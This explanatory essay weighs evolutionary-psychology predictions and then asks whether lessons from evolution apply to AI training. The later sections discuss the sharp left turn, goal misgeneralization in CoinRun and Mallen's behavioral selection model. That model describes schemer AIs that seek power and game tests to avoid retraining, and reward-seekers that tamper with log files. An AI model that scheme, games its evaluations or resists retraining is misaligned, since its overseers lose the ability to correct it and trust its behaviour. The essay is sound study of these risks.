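A bolder prediction is that women should find masculine men more attractive around ovulation, particularly for short relationships. Martie Haselton, a psychologist at UCLA, explained the reasoning in a UCLA article (2014). Ancestral women would have benefited from a kind partner who helped raise the children, and also from a father with good genes, which a masculine face and body might indicate. If few men offered both, a woman could have done best with a reliable long-term partner and a secret affair timed for her most fertile days.

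Unlike Buss's predictions, the prediction that women's mate preferences shift over the menstrual cycle didn't repeat common knowledge, and at first it seemed to succeed. A 2008 review counted 16 significant results out of 18. But in 2014 two research groups combined the studies statistically and reached opposite conclusions. Kelly Gildersleeve, Haselton and Melissa Fales reported robust shifts. *Meta-Analysis of Menstrual Cycle Effects on Women's Mate Preferences* (Wood, Kressel and colleagues, 2014) covered 58 reports and found little support. The few shifts it found appeared only in published work, had declined over time, and came from studies that defined the fertile phase loosely. Each group included someone with a stake in the answer. Wood, for example, co-authored social role theory.

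The definition of the fertile phase matters because a woman can conceive on only about six days of each cycle. In a 1994 study, women in the first 20 days of their cycle preferred darker-skinned men more than women later in the cycle did. Wood and colleagues reanalyzed the data using the chance of conception on each day and found a correlation of −0.02 between that chance and the preference. Because the cycle can be divided in many ways, a researcher has a good chance of finding a difference with at least one of them. Wood (2016) later argued that the rival meta-analysis showed signs of the same problems, and that some of the original studies had reported results for only 54% of their participants.

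Larger studies with direct hormone measurements have since gone against the prediction. In *No Compelling Evidence that Preferences for Facial Masculinity Track Changes* (Jones, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 584 women chose between masculine and feminine versions of the same men's faces, most of them in at least five weekly sessions. Earlier studies that tested the same women repeatedly and found an effect averaged 40 participants. Among the 351 women tested while not using hormonal contraception, changes in the two main fertility hormones, measured in saliva, did not predict changes in preference. Women on the pill, who don't normally ovulate, preferred masculine faces slightly more than other women did, the opposite of what the theory implies.

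*Birth control pills do not alter women's preferences for masculine faces*, a 2025 news report by Dolan, describes a study that also found no meaningful difference in preferences between women on the pill and women on a placebo. This is better evidence about the pill than a comparison of users with non-users, because women who choose to take it may differ from other women in many ways.

*Preferences across the Menstrual Cycle for Masculinity and Symmetry* found no shift with photographs of real men, and suggested that earlier studies had found one because they used computer-altered faces. But Jones and colleagues used computer-altered faces and found no shift either.

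Juenger's preregistered study, *Fertile women evaluate male bodies as more attractive, regardless of masculinity*, followed 157 women over two cycles. When fertile, the women rated men's bodies in general as more attractive, but they did not become pickier about masculinity. *Psychological cycle shifts redux* (Gangestad, 2019) notes that the men were rated as more attractive both as long-term partners and for sex. Another preregistered study, *A longitudinal evaluation of ovulatory cycle shifts in women's mate attraction* by Stern, Kordsmeyer and Penke, had 257 women rate men's bodies, women's bodies and ordinary objects, and reported only weak evidence of changes around ovulation.

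The study by Jones and colleagues did support one part of the original reasoning. The women in it generally preferred masculine faces more for a short relationship than for a long one. This preference fits the idea of a trade-off between good genes and good parenting, but it doesn't require any mechanism that tracks fertility.

### Recognizing siblings

Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection should favor avoiding sex with siblings. It should also favor helping siblings, who share many of one's genes. Both require some way of recognizing siblings. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people become sexually indifferent or averse to those they grew up with. Sigmund Freud thought instead that children desire their relatives and that societies need a taboo to stop them.

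Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a more detailed prediction in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007). An older child can watch their mother nurse a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn, and has to rely on a weaker cue, the number of years they have lived together. Years of living together should therefore matter much more to younger siblings than to older siblings who saw their mother care for the baby.

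The researchers asked about 600 people about their childhoods, how much they helped each sibling, and how disgusting they found the thought of sex with that sibling. The answers followed the predicted pattern for both helping and disgust. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern for helping in six studies from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina.

A theory that people are kinder to those they know well would not predict this difference between older and younger siblings. A theory that people just learn the incest taboo would not predict it either, since both siblings learn the same taboo. The studies therefore tested which cues people use, not only how people behave on average. They did not observe the "kinship index" that Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides think the brain calculates from these cues. The evidence also comes from people's own reports, and families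 in which children live together longer may differ in other ways.

If growing up together is the cue that makes siblings sexually averse to each other, unrelated children raised in the same home should also develop this aversion. In parts of Taiwan, families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her alongside her future husband. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than marriages between people who met as adults. Adopted girls may also have had harder lives, which could explain some of the difference.

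A similar claim about Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in groups, now looks weaker. Researchers had reported that members of the same group almost never married each other. But when Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up this way, many recalled attraction or indifference to their peers, and few described a strong aversion. They may have avoided marrying each other for social reasons.

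### Favoring sons or daughters

In 1973 Trivers and Dan Willard predicted that parents in good condition should favor sons and parents in poor condition should favor daughters. Suppose strong sons have 6 children on average because they can win many mates, weak sons have 1, and daughters of either kind have 3. A mother who can raise strong offspring will then have more grandchildren through a son (6 against 3), while a mother who can raise only weak offspring will have more through a daughter (3 against 1). Trivers and Willard suggested that the argument could apply to rich and poor human families.

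Parents' social status could affect either how many sons they have or how well they treat them. Any effect on births is tiny. Douglas Almond and Lena Edlund (2007) analyzed 48 million births to white mothers in the United States and found that married and better-educated mothers had very slightly more sons. Martin Kolk and Sebastian Schnettler (2016) found no effect of social status on the sex ratio in about 3 million Swedish births.

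Small studies of the sex ratio can mislead. Satoshi Kanazawa reported in 2007 that very attractive parents were more likely to have daughters. In his data on about 3,000 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 48% of other parents' children. Andrew Gelman and David Weakliem (2009) pointed out that most known influences on the sex ratio change it by less than one percentage point. Even with two equal groups of 1,500 children, chance gives the difference a standard error of about 1.8 points. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take 500,000 children in each group. When Gelman and Weakliem checked the children of *People* magazine's "most beautiful people" from 1995 to 2000, 157 out of 329 were girls, or 48%.

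The evidence on how parents treat their children is mixed. Matthew Keller, Randolph Nesse and Sandra Hofferth (2001) looked for the effect in American families and found none. The anthropologist Lee Cronk found it among the Mukogodo, a poor group in Kenya. Mukogodo parents took daughters to the clinic more often than sons, although mothers tended to say they preferred sons. Girls could marry into wealthier neighboring groups, while boys often struggled to afford a bride. This fits Trivers and Willard's reasoning, but parents who simply noticed that daughters had better prospects might have done the same.

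### How the predictions compare

| Prediction | Ahead of the evidence? | Does a rival theory predict it? | Average behavior | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men say they want looks more, women money | Only the worldwide reach | Yes | Confirmed, modest size | Doubtful, since feelings about real partners show no difference |
| People value looks more where disease is common | Yes | No | Not confirmed | Not tested |
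| Fertile women prefer masculine men more | Yes | No | Absent in the largest study of faces | No link to hormones |
| Older and younger siblings rely on different cues | Yes | Not by familiarity or taboo alone | Confirmed | Cues supported, brain process inferred |
| Better-off parents favor sons | Yes | Sometimes | Tiny or absent in large birth records, mixed for care | Unknown |

Five well-known cases can't give a success rate for the whole field. Among them, the prediction closest to common knowledge did well, and most of the riskier ones failed or had smaller effects in large samples. The sibling study is the exception. It had specified which information each child would have, so the theory predicted a difference between people in the same family, where many rival explanations don't apply.

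### By-products and untested stories

Gould and Lewontin's 1979 essay, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, argued that a trait can look designed for a purpose when it is a by-product of something else. Their example was the curved triangular spaces left in the corners when a dome rests on arches. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin also objected that biologists divided animals into separate traits and invented a use for each one.

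Gould and Lewontin criticized a study of bluebirds by David Barash. He put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterward. The returning males became less aggressive each time, both to the model and to their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity only while it could still reduce the number of offspring they father. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the model was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing the model to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers who tried to confirm the result in a related species saw no aggression toward the females.

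The by-product argument applies to the menstrual cycle research. If women find men's bodies more attractive in general on fertile days, selection may have favored this, or it may be a side effect of hormones that have other functions. Haselton and Gildersleeve also considered it plausible that shifts in preference evolved in an ancestor of humans and remain only as a leftover. These histories predict much the same behavior today, so finding a shift would not have shown which was right.

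Buss, Haselton and colleagues replied in 1998 that by-product explanations need evidence too, and that anyone who calls a trait a by-product should say what it is a by-product of and test that. Timothy Ketelaar and Bruce Ellis (2000) answered the complaint that evolutionary explanations can't be proved wrong. They argued that researchers should judge a broad theory, such as Trivers's theory of parental investment, by whether it keeps leading to new predictions that succeed. They added that particular hypotheses derived from the theory can fail without refuting it.

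The menstrual cycle research supports the claim that particular hypotheses can fail, though showing this took more than 20 years and much larger samples. But this defense, like the similar one of optimality models, doesn't help much with forecasting, because a forecaster needs to know how often such hypotheses have succeeded.

### Matching present minds to ancestral ones

The philosopher Subrena Smith made a more radical objection in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020). She argued that a researcher who explains a behavior by ancestral selection has to show that the present mechanism corresponds to one that selection favored in the past, descended from it, and still has the same function. She calls this the matching problem. Similar behavior is not enough to solve it, because minds don't fossilize and people can learn to solve an old problem in a new way. She concluded that evolutionary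 psychology in its current form is impossible.

The anthropologist Edward Hagen replied that the same standard would rule out much of biology. Researchers can study how living hearts are built and work out that they pump blood, without matching them to ancestral hearts. Evolutionary psychologists say they do the same when they infer a mechanism's function from how well it fits a problem.

The comparison with the heart works better for some psychological mechanisms than for others. Anatomists can see the heart's valves and chambers and compare them across thousands of species. Psychologists usually have only behavior, which many different mechanisms could produce. The evidence from sibling research is closer to what anatomists have, because researchers have identified some of the mechanism's inputs and because many other mammals also avoid mating with animals they grew up with. A preference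 for good financial prospects has no obvious counterpart in other species.

Smith's objection is also more about explaining behavior than predicting it. Researchers can check whether younger siblings respond to years of living together without knowing anything about the Stone Age. A successful prediction is useful whether or not the story behind it is true. The history matters more when a forecaster extends the prediction to untested conditions, because a learned habit and an inherited aversion could lead to different behavior there.

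## Whether lessons from evolution apply to gradient descent

The best-known forecast of AI goals from biology uses humans as its evidence. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, published a post about the "sharp left turn". This is his term for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to many new areas but its good behavior does not.

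Selection favored inclusive fitness in our ancestors, meaning the number of gene copies an individual passes on through its own offspring and through the help it gives relatives. Apes couldn't reason about their genes, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans can, but they kept wanting food and sex for their own sake rather than to spread their genes, and they invented condoms to have sex without conceiving. Soares concluded that training an AI for an objective need not produce a mind that aims at it, and that the mismatch may stay hidden until the AI becomes more capable.

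In a second post that year, Soares asked readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculates which places are safe and have plenty of food. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept if the module worked better, but Soares would refuse and expected his readers to as well. He hoped nobody would dispute that humans do not aim at fitness, but he expected more argument over whether the future would go badly if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness.

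Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, repeated the argument in Chapter 4 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". One of the book's examples, cited in Transformer's *Book Review*, is that someone designing natural selection would not have expected humans to invent calorie-free sweeteners. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be as hard to predict what a powerful AI will do as it would have been to predict ice cream or the peacock's tail.

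The argument from human evolution to AI training has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, humans are a counterexample to the rule that a mind aims at whatever its training rewarded, and one counterexample is enough to refute the rule. In the strong version, the human case also indicates how far an AI's goals are likely to be from the intended ones. One species is little evidence for that, and most replies are more effective against the strong version. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review from January 2025, lists the main posts on both sides.

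### Fitness as a measure

Kaj Sotala objected in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and is not itself what selection favors. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths and lets all the pale ones breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each copy of the pale gene then leaves 45 copies in the next generation, against 32.5 for each copy of the dark gene. These numbers are the genes' fitness, but the breeder was selecting for pale color. In nature, the favored trait also changes, as when factory soot favored dark moths in English cities and cleaner air later favored pale ones.

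On this view, selection gave people a desire for sex, a desire for children and a tendency to weigh family size against circumstances, and people still have all of these. Parents limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Sotala therefore drew a more hopeful lesson than Soares, that a developer who rewards the same thing throughout training should be more likely to get an AI that does that thing.

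This description of human evolution is fair, but it is much easier to give in hindsight. An ancestor who wanted sex and one who wanted sex that could lead to children would have behaved in much the same way, so a forecaster watching them could not have known which desire selection had produced. Keeping the selection rule constant doesn't solve the problem either. The Dekalb breeders did that and still couldn't tell whether they were selecting for "laying eggs" or "laying eggs when alone".

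### Human numbers

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell measures humanity's evolutionary success by its population, not by people's motives. He puts that success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually stopped minds from serving genetic reproduction, there should be ruins left by earlier species that became too intelligent to reproduce, and nobody has found any.

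Commenters replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they make the population larger. A gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species will spread, even if each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less and the species then dies out. The missing ruins don't show much either, because we know of only one species that has reached this stage, and nobody would be asking the question if it had failed.

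Cannell's reply also addresses a different claim from Soares's. Someone could have correctly predicted that humans would become numerous without knowing what they would want. Cannell has accepted that his comparison fails if a single AI suddenly takes over the world, which he likens to one medieval person doing so by magic. The aims of billions of people may average out to something close to spreading their genes, but one person's aims may not.

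### Learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that genes build a brain with a learning process and some built-in rewards, and that a person then acquires values by learning rather than inheriting them in the genes. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. Most of what the brain has learned is lost when the person dies, apart from what culture passes on. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce the AI's behavior, without this intermediate stage.

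If Pope is right, ancestral and modern people are like two training runs on different data, because each modern person has a new brain that learns from modern experience. They would be expected to behave differently, so the human case is not an example of a trained system behaving differently in a new environment. Pope considers learning within a lifetime a closer comparison for AI training.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one development in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to everything else. He says that standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Others reply that gradient descent can't adjust a value separately from the rest of the network. It makes whatever small changes lower the loss, regardless of how those changes work inside the network. Some AI training also has something like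 Pope's intermediate stage, since developers may train a reward model on people's judgments and then use it to train the AI.

Pope's objection is strong against the human case but weaker against the mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt. An adult *Ephoron virgo* lives for only a few hours, which leaves little time to learn from modern experience. It is also unclear whether comparing training with childhood would improve forecasts, because nobody has an equation that predicts adults' values from the rewards they received as children. Pope himself considers learning within a lifetime more informative than evolution, which he calls a very low bar, but not especially informative.

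### Does the human case add anything?

Training rewards certain behavior in certain situations, and many different goals could produce that behavior there but lead to different behavior elsewhere. This argument may not need the example of human evolution. The researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether someone who already accepts the argument learns anything more from the fact that humans care about things besides their genes. He thought it would probably have been more worrying to find that humans cared only about spreading their genes.

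Garfinkel suggested looking at how specific human dispositions carried over to modern life, using violence as an example. Ancestors who killed at random were often killed or ostracized, but killing sometimes benefited the killer, and by high estimates the average ancestor killed about 0.25 people. Most people today are very reluctant to kill. This reluctance is weaker when the method is unlike anything in the ancestral environment, such as a drone strike rather than a rock, and a small minority of people have almost none. Garfinkel found this moderately reassuring and gave it "a B-".

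Garfinkel's example is more informative about AI than the fact that people use condoms, because it describes how one disposition changed in new conditions and by roughly how much. But Garfinkel already knew how people behave, so the example is a postdiction. One reply was that we would learn more from language models, since researchers know what is in their training data and can change it and retrain them.

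Human evolution refutes the idea that a mind trained hard enough on a simple objective will automatically pursue that objective. Few people defend that idea once someone states it. In Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist calls it "a really dumb idea" and argues instead that developers can learn which training produces which goals.

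### Comparing the processes

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes in a population | Genes in a population | Usually one set of parameters, which changes over time |
| What carries the signal | Which individuals leave descendants | Which animals the breeder chooses | The slope of the loss for every parameter |
| How often it arrives | Every generation | Every generation | With every batch of data |
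| Who chooses the environment | Nobody | The breeder, in part | The developer |
| Can the run be repeated? | Not for human evolution | Yes, with replicate lines | Yes, but at great cost for the largest models |
| Can people inspect the result? | Genes and bodies, but not ancestral minds | Genes, bodies and behavior | Every parameter, though few are understood |

*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes training as selection in a way that the first row omits. It treats the random starting parameters as the variation and gradient descent as the process that strengthens useful patterns among them. Unlike evolution, this process has only one round and adds no new variation to what the network has learned. Training on a new task affects the whole network and can destroy earlier abilities, so a forecast based on one stage of training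 may fail after the next.

Gradient descent also gets far more information from each step than natural selection got from each generation. In the book's online supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection had to fit everything into 3 billion DNA letters, or about 750 megabytes, and could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent calculates a slope for each of billions or trillions of parameters on every batch.

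Some people think friendly AI is less likely because a model can store more detailed behavior than a genome can. A genome has no room for complete instructions on when to fake friendship, so genes that made people into real friends were a simple way to make them look like good ones. A model trained by gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so its training depends less on that shortcut.

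Davis's optimist draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference between evolution and training. Selection depends only on which genes spread, so it can favor any odd drive that happens to help them spread. A developer can supply billions of examples of the right output, which rule out far more of these drives than selection does.

Both arguments may be partly right. More examples narrow down what a model does in similar situations, but its behavior elsewhere depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training equally well. That bias sometimes helps. For example, the pessimist in the dialogue expects the shortest program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly for every number up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) to work for larger numbers too. A vast number of other programs are also correct up to a googol but fail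 beyond it. Nobody has shown that the goals a model learns in training will carry over to new situations in the same way.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, compares developers with dog breeders because both choose the environment and decide what counts as success. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Gradient descent might work better than breeding because it doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. A language model can also represent what people want from it, which a dog's genome can't. The author accepts that a model can represent what people want without acting on it, and that no analogy replaces experiments on real models.

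Davis's pessimist points out that breeding also produces surprises. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae instead of breeding less. The optimist answers that these results surprise only breeders who have not thought carefully about the pressures they apply. That standard is hard to meet, since even breeders who choose the environment themselves, as the Dekalb breeders did, can miss a side effect.

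Developers have better opportunities than breeders to check their results. They can copy a trained model exactly and test the copies in thousands of situations. They can also train small models many times, whereas nobody can rerun evolution to test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that, restarted from around the jellyfish stage, it would almost certainly not produce the same results. For the largest models, developers have to extrapolate from smaller ones. Pope quotes an OpenAI report that predicted some aspects of the performance of GPT-4, a language model, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. This resembles the power law that predicted the fitness of Lenski's bacteria. It predicts how much something that training directly improves will change, but not what goals the model will have.

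### A shared equation

A step of gradient descent can take the same form as Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ:

Δθ = −M∇L

Here θ is the list of parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss for each one, and M is a matrix of learning rates, which determine how far the parameters move. In plain gradient descent every parameter has the same learning rate. Adam, a widely used variant, gives each parameter its own rate and keeps adjusting it.

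Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both formulas from the Price equation, which splits the change in any average into parts. One of those parts is the covariance that biologists used to estimate genetic change in the snow voles. (This is the same Steven Frank who tested sex-ratio theory on fig wasps.) His general formula is

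Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ can stand for traits or parameters. The force f pushes toward better performance, like β in Lande's equation or −∇L in training. M rescales that push. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

Frank describes the formula as a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. Any change can be divided up this way, so the fact that the formula fits both selection and training is no evidence that they produce similar minds. M also has a different source in each case. In a population, it is the covariance matrix of the traits. With a single individual, the variances and covariances are zero, so M has to come from something else, such as the curvature of the loss or a learning rate that the developer sets. This is why selection can't improve a flock of genetically identical hens, while gradient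 descent can keep improving a single model.

The likeness is more useful for predicting side effects, if we apply it to behaviors instead of parameters. Suppose two behaviors depend on three parameters:

z₁ = θ₁ + θ₂

z₂ = θ₃ − θ₂

Training favors an increase in both, with a strength of 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The push is then 0.5 on θ₁, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on θ₂, and 0.2 on θ₃. With a learning rate of 2, the parameters rise by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, so

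Δz₁ = 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6

Δz₂ = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

These are the same results that Lande's equation gave for two traits with variances of 4 and a covariance of −2. The second behavior declines although training favors it, because both behaviors depend on θ₂ in opposite ways. In general, the counterpart of G is

K = ηJJᵀ

where η is the learning rate, J is a table of how much each parameter affects each behavior, and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Machine-learning researchers call JJᵀ the neural tangent kernel.

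A developer can in principle calculate K from the model itself before training it further, whereas breeders have to estimate G from many related animals. This works at least for behaviors that can be written as a number, such as the probability of a particular answer. But K changes as the parameters change, much as G changed in the mustard plants bred for height, so it predicts the next small step better than the result of a long training run. Like G, K covers only what someone has thought to list, which for K means particular behaviors in particular situations.

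### Which causes of failure carry over

Some of the reasons that biological forecasts failed have no close counterpart in AI training, while others apply almost unchanged.

| Cause of the failed forecast | Biological example | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Good conditions raised both the trait and fitness | Snow voles | Mostly random noise in reinforcement learning |
| The genetic estimates were imprecise | Many wild populations | Weak, because developers can calculate slopes |
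| Too few parents caused inbreeding | Dairy cattle | None |
| Selection changed with the weather | Partridge pea | Only if the data or rewards change |
| Nobody had recorded the past selection pressure | Human mate preferences | Weak, because developers can keep the data and the loss |
| Chance made replicate lines differ | Citrate use in bacteria | Yes, through random starting parameters and the order of the data |
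| Unlisted traits changed too | Aggression in hens | Yes |
| Different mechanisms earned the same score | Maze rats | Yes |
| A cue failed in a new environment | Mayflies | Yes |

Reinforcement learning can produce a misleading link like the one between weight and fitness in snow voles, because a successful attempt may reinforce every action in it, including useless ones. But in this respect, training is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection in the wild. The model chooses its actions partly at random, so an action with no effect on the reward gains nothing on average over many attempts.

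The citrate case applies only partly to gradient descent, which doesn't depend on rare mutations. Gradient descent can still miss a good solution if every small step toward it raises the loss. The solutions it can reach may therefore depend on what the model learned earlier, just as the citrate mutation helped only some of the bacterial strains.

The causes of error that don't apply to gradient descent mostly affected forecasts of how far a known trait would move. Developers should therefore be able to predict a test score better than biologists could predict the weight of a vole. A full training record helps less when several mechanisms would have produced the same score. Tryon, for example, had complete records of his rats' errors but could not tell from them why the two lines differed.

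## Predicting the goals of reinforcement learning agents

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Suppose a developer trains an agent, here a neural network that chooses the player's moves, on levels where the coin always lies at the right-hand end. Touching the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. At least two goals fit this training:

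| Goal | Reward with the coin at the right-hand end | Reward with the coin elsewhere, off the agent's path |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go right | 10 | 0 |

When the coin is at the end, both goals lead to the same moves, so the developer has to put the coin somewhere else to find out which goal the agent has learned.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With the coin in a random place, their agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent in a new environment remains competent but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage.

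The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because an agent running right touches many coins by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they depend on simpler features. The proxy "go right" fits this, but it's hard to know in advance what a network will learn easily. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the reward favored color over shape.

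*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback is always correct. Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather and can check its answers only against a station's measurements. An honest AI, which reports what it believes, can earn the same reward as one that gives whatever answer the developers would judge true. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to produce either AI.

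### Training levels that separate two goals

One remedy is to move the coin during training as well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to seek the coin wherever it was.

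Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explained why an agent may learn the wrong goal even when a few training levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose an agent should find cheese in a maze, the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training levels, and scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the other levels, or at most 0.01 on average across all levels. If training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may stop with this agent. More generally, they proved that standard training can end with the wrong goal whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the remaining gap between the agent's average score and the best possible.

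An alternative is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. Its regret in a level is

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

Minimax regret training aims to minimize the agent's worst-case regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in exactly the levels where the goals require different behavior, so training concentrates on those levels. If training gets within 0.02 of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average score on any other mix of the same levels will be within 0.02 of the best possible.

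The researchers tested this in three kinds of maze. With standard training, agents needed about 10% of levels to separate the goals before they learned the intended one in two kinds of maze, and about 1% in the third. Regret-based methods generally needed fewer such levels. When the researchers gave the most flexible of these methods the true best score for each level, it worked well in all three kinds of maze, even if only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

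Developers usually have to estimate the best possible score, though, and their estimate can be wrong. In a maze where the agent collects keys to open chests, the same method did worse than standard training when it estimated the best score from the agent's own attempts. Chests were scarce in the levels that separated the goals, so the agent rarely did well there by chance, and the method underestimated how much better the agent could do. When no training level separated the goals, the method worked only if it could edit levels to create some that did.

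A developer can use this training without predicting which wrong goal the agent might learn, but must be able to create levels that expose that goal and reward the agent correctly in them. A forecaster also needs to know what share of the training levels distinguishes the wrong goal from the intended one. Even then, no single threshold applies to every environment, since 2% made a large difference in CoinRun but not in two of these mazes.

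### The behavioral selection model

Nobody can list every goal that fits a large AI system's training. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen proposes asking which kinds of motivation the training would favor. A motivation here is anything in the AI that favors actions expected to lead to a certain result. It gains influence over the AI's behavior if those actions earn high reward, because training then reinforces whatever produced them.

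Mallen draws this as a causal graph. His example is an AI trained on programming problems, which gets reward for passing tests and for a good rating from another model. In simplified form:

actions → tests passed and good ratings → reward → influence after training → long-term results

One can judge a motivation by finding its target on the graph and checking whether pursuing that target would also increase the motivation's influence after training. For example, an AI might aim for a high reward number in the log files. If its best way to get one is to pass the tests, training reinforces this motivation. If it can edit the log file without changing the reward that training uses, editing the file does not increase the motivation's influence.

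Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible on this graph:

| Kind | What it pursues | Why training favors it | Likely behavior after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after training | Its aim is success in training, or close to it | Probably keeps doing what training would reinforce |
| Schemer | A long-term result, such as making paperclips | It needs influence after training to get that result | Tries to gain power |
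| Kludge | A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater | Together, these aims earn the maximum reward | Depends on the mixture |

The motivation a developer intends may not be among those that earn the most reward in training. For example, if some of the tests used to grade an AI's code contain mistakes, an AI that only wants to write correct code will fail those tests and earn less reward than one that wants to pass every test.

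All three kinds lead to the same behavior in training, much as Tryon's rats could earn the same maze score for different reasons. Mallen compares the model to Bayesian reasoning, in which the final odds depend on both the starting odds and the evidence:

final odds = starting odds × relative success in training

If a schemer and a reward-seeker earn exactly the same reward, their relative success is 1, and training leaves the odds where they started. The forecast then depends entirely on the prior, meaning how likely each motivation was before its rewards are taken into account. (Mallen notes that the comparison isn't exact, because enough training can wash out some parts of the prior but not others.)

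The arguments about the prior favor different candidates. One simple, general aim may be easier for a network to represent than a long list of special cases, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. Nearly all of the many possible long-term goals would make an AI scheme, which favors schemers. Narrow habits need less reasoning, which favors kludges. The personas that a language model has learned from its training text may matter too. Mallen doesn't put numbers on any of these considerations, so the result is a list of candidates with some reasons to favor each, rather than a single forecast.

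Further tests can narrow down an AI's possible goals. Developers could credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, while a schemer, which wants influence after training, would refuse because accepting might lead the developers to retrain it. But if developers reject every AI that fails this test, they may select schemers that pass it.

### Objections to the model

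Oliver Habryka objected that the model leaves out reflection, which he expects to be a main influence on what powerful AIs want. An AI that thinks about its own aims may revise them in ways one would not predict from its rewards. In a May 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen agreed that reflection might even be the dominant cause of their motivations. He also expects AIs to influence one another's motivations once they can share memories and keep learning, much as culture shapes people's. He still considers the model quite predictive in the short to medium term.

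Other commenters thought the prior deserved more attention. One pointed out that counting possible schemers proves nothing without knowing which goals a neural network tends to learn. Another argued that the first dangerous AIs will probably be far from optimal at earning reward, so knowing which motivations would be optimal may not help much. This commenter also said the model doesn't fit training on documents that describe the character developers want. Mallen replied that the graph can include any selection process, though the result might be complicated.

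The order of events in training may also matter. If training penalizes an AI early on for a particular way of cheating, the AI may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates how the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. Mallen accepts that his model won't help much if this effect is strong.

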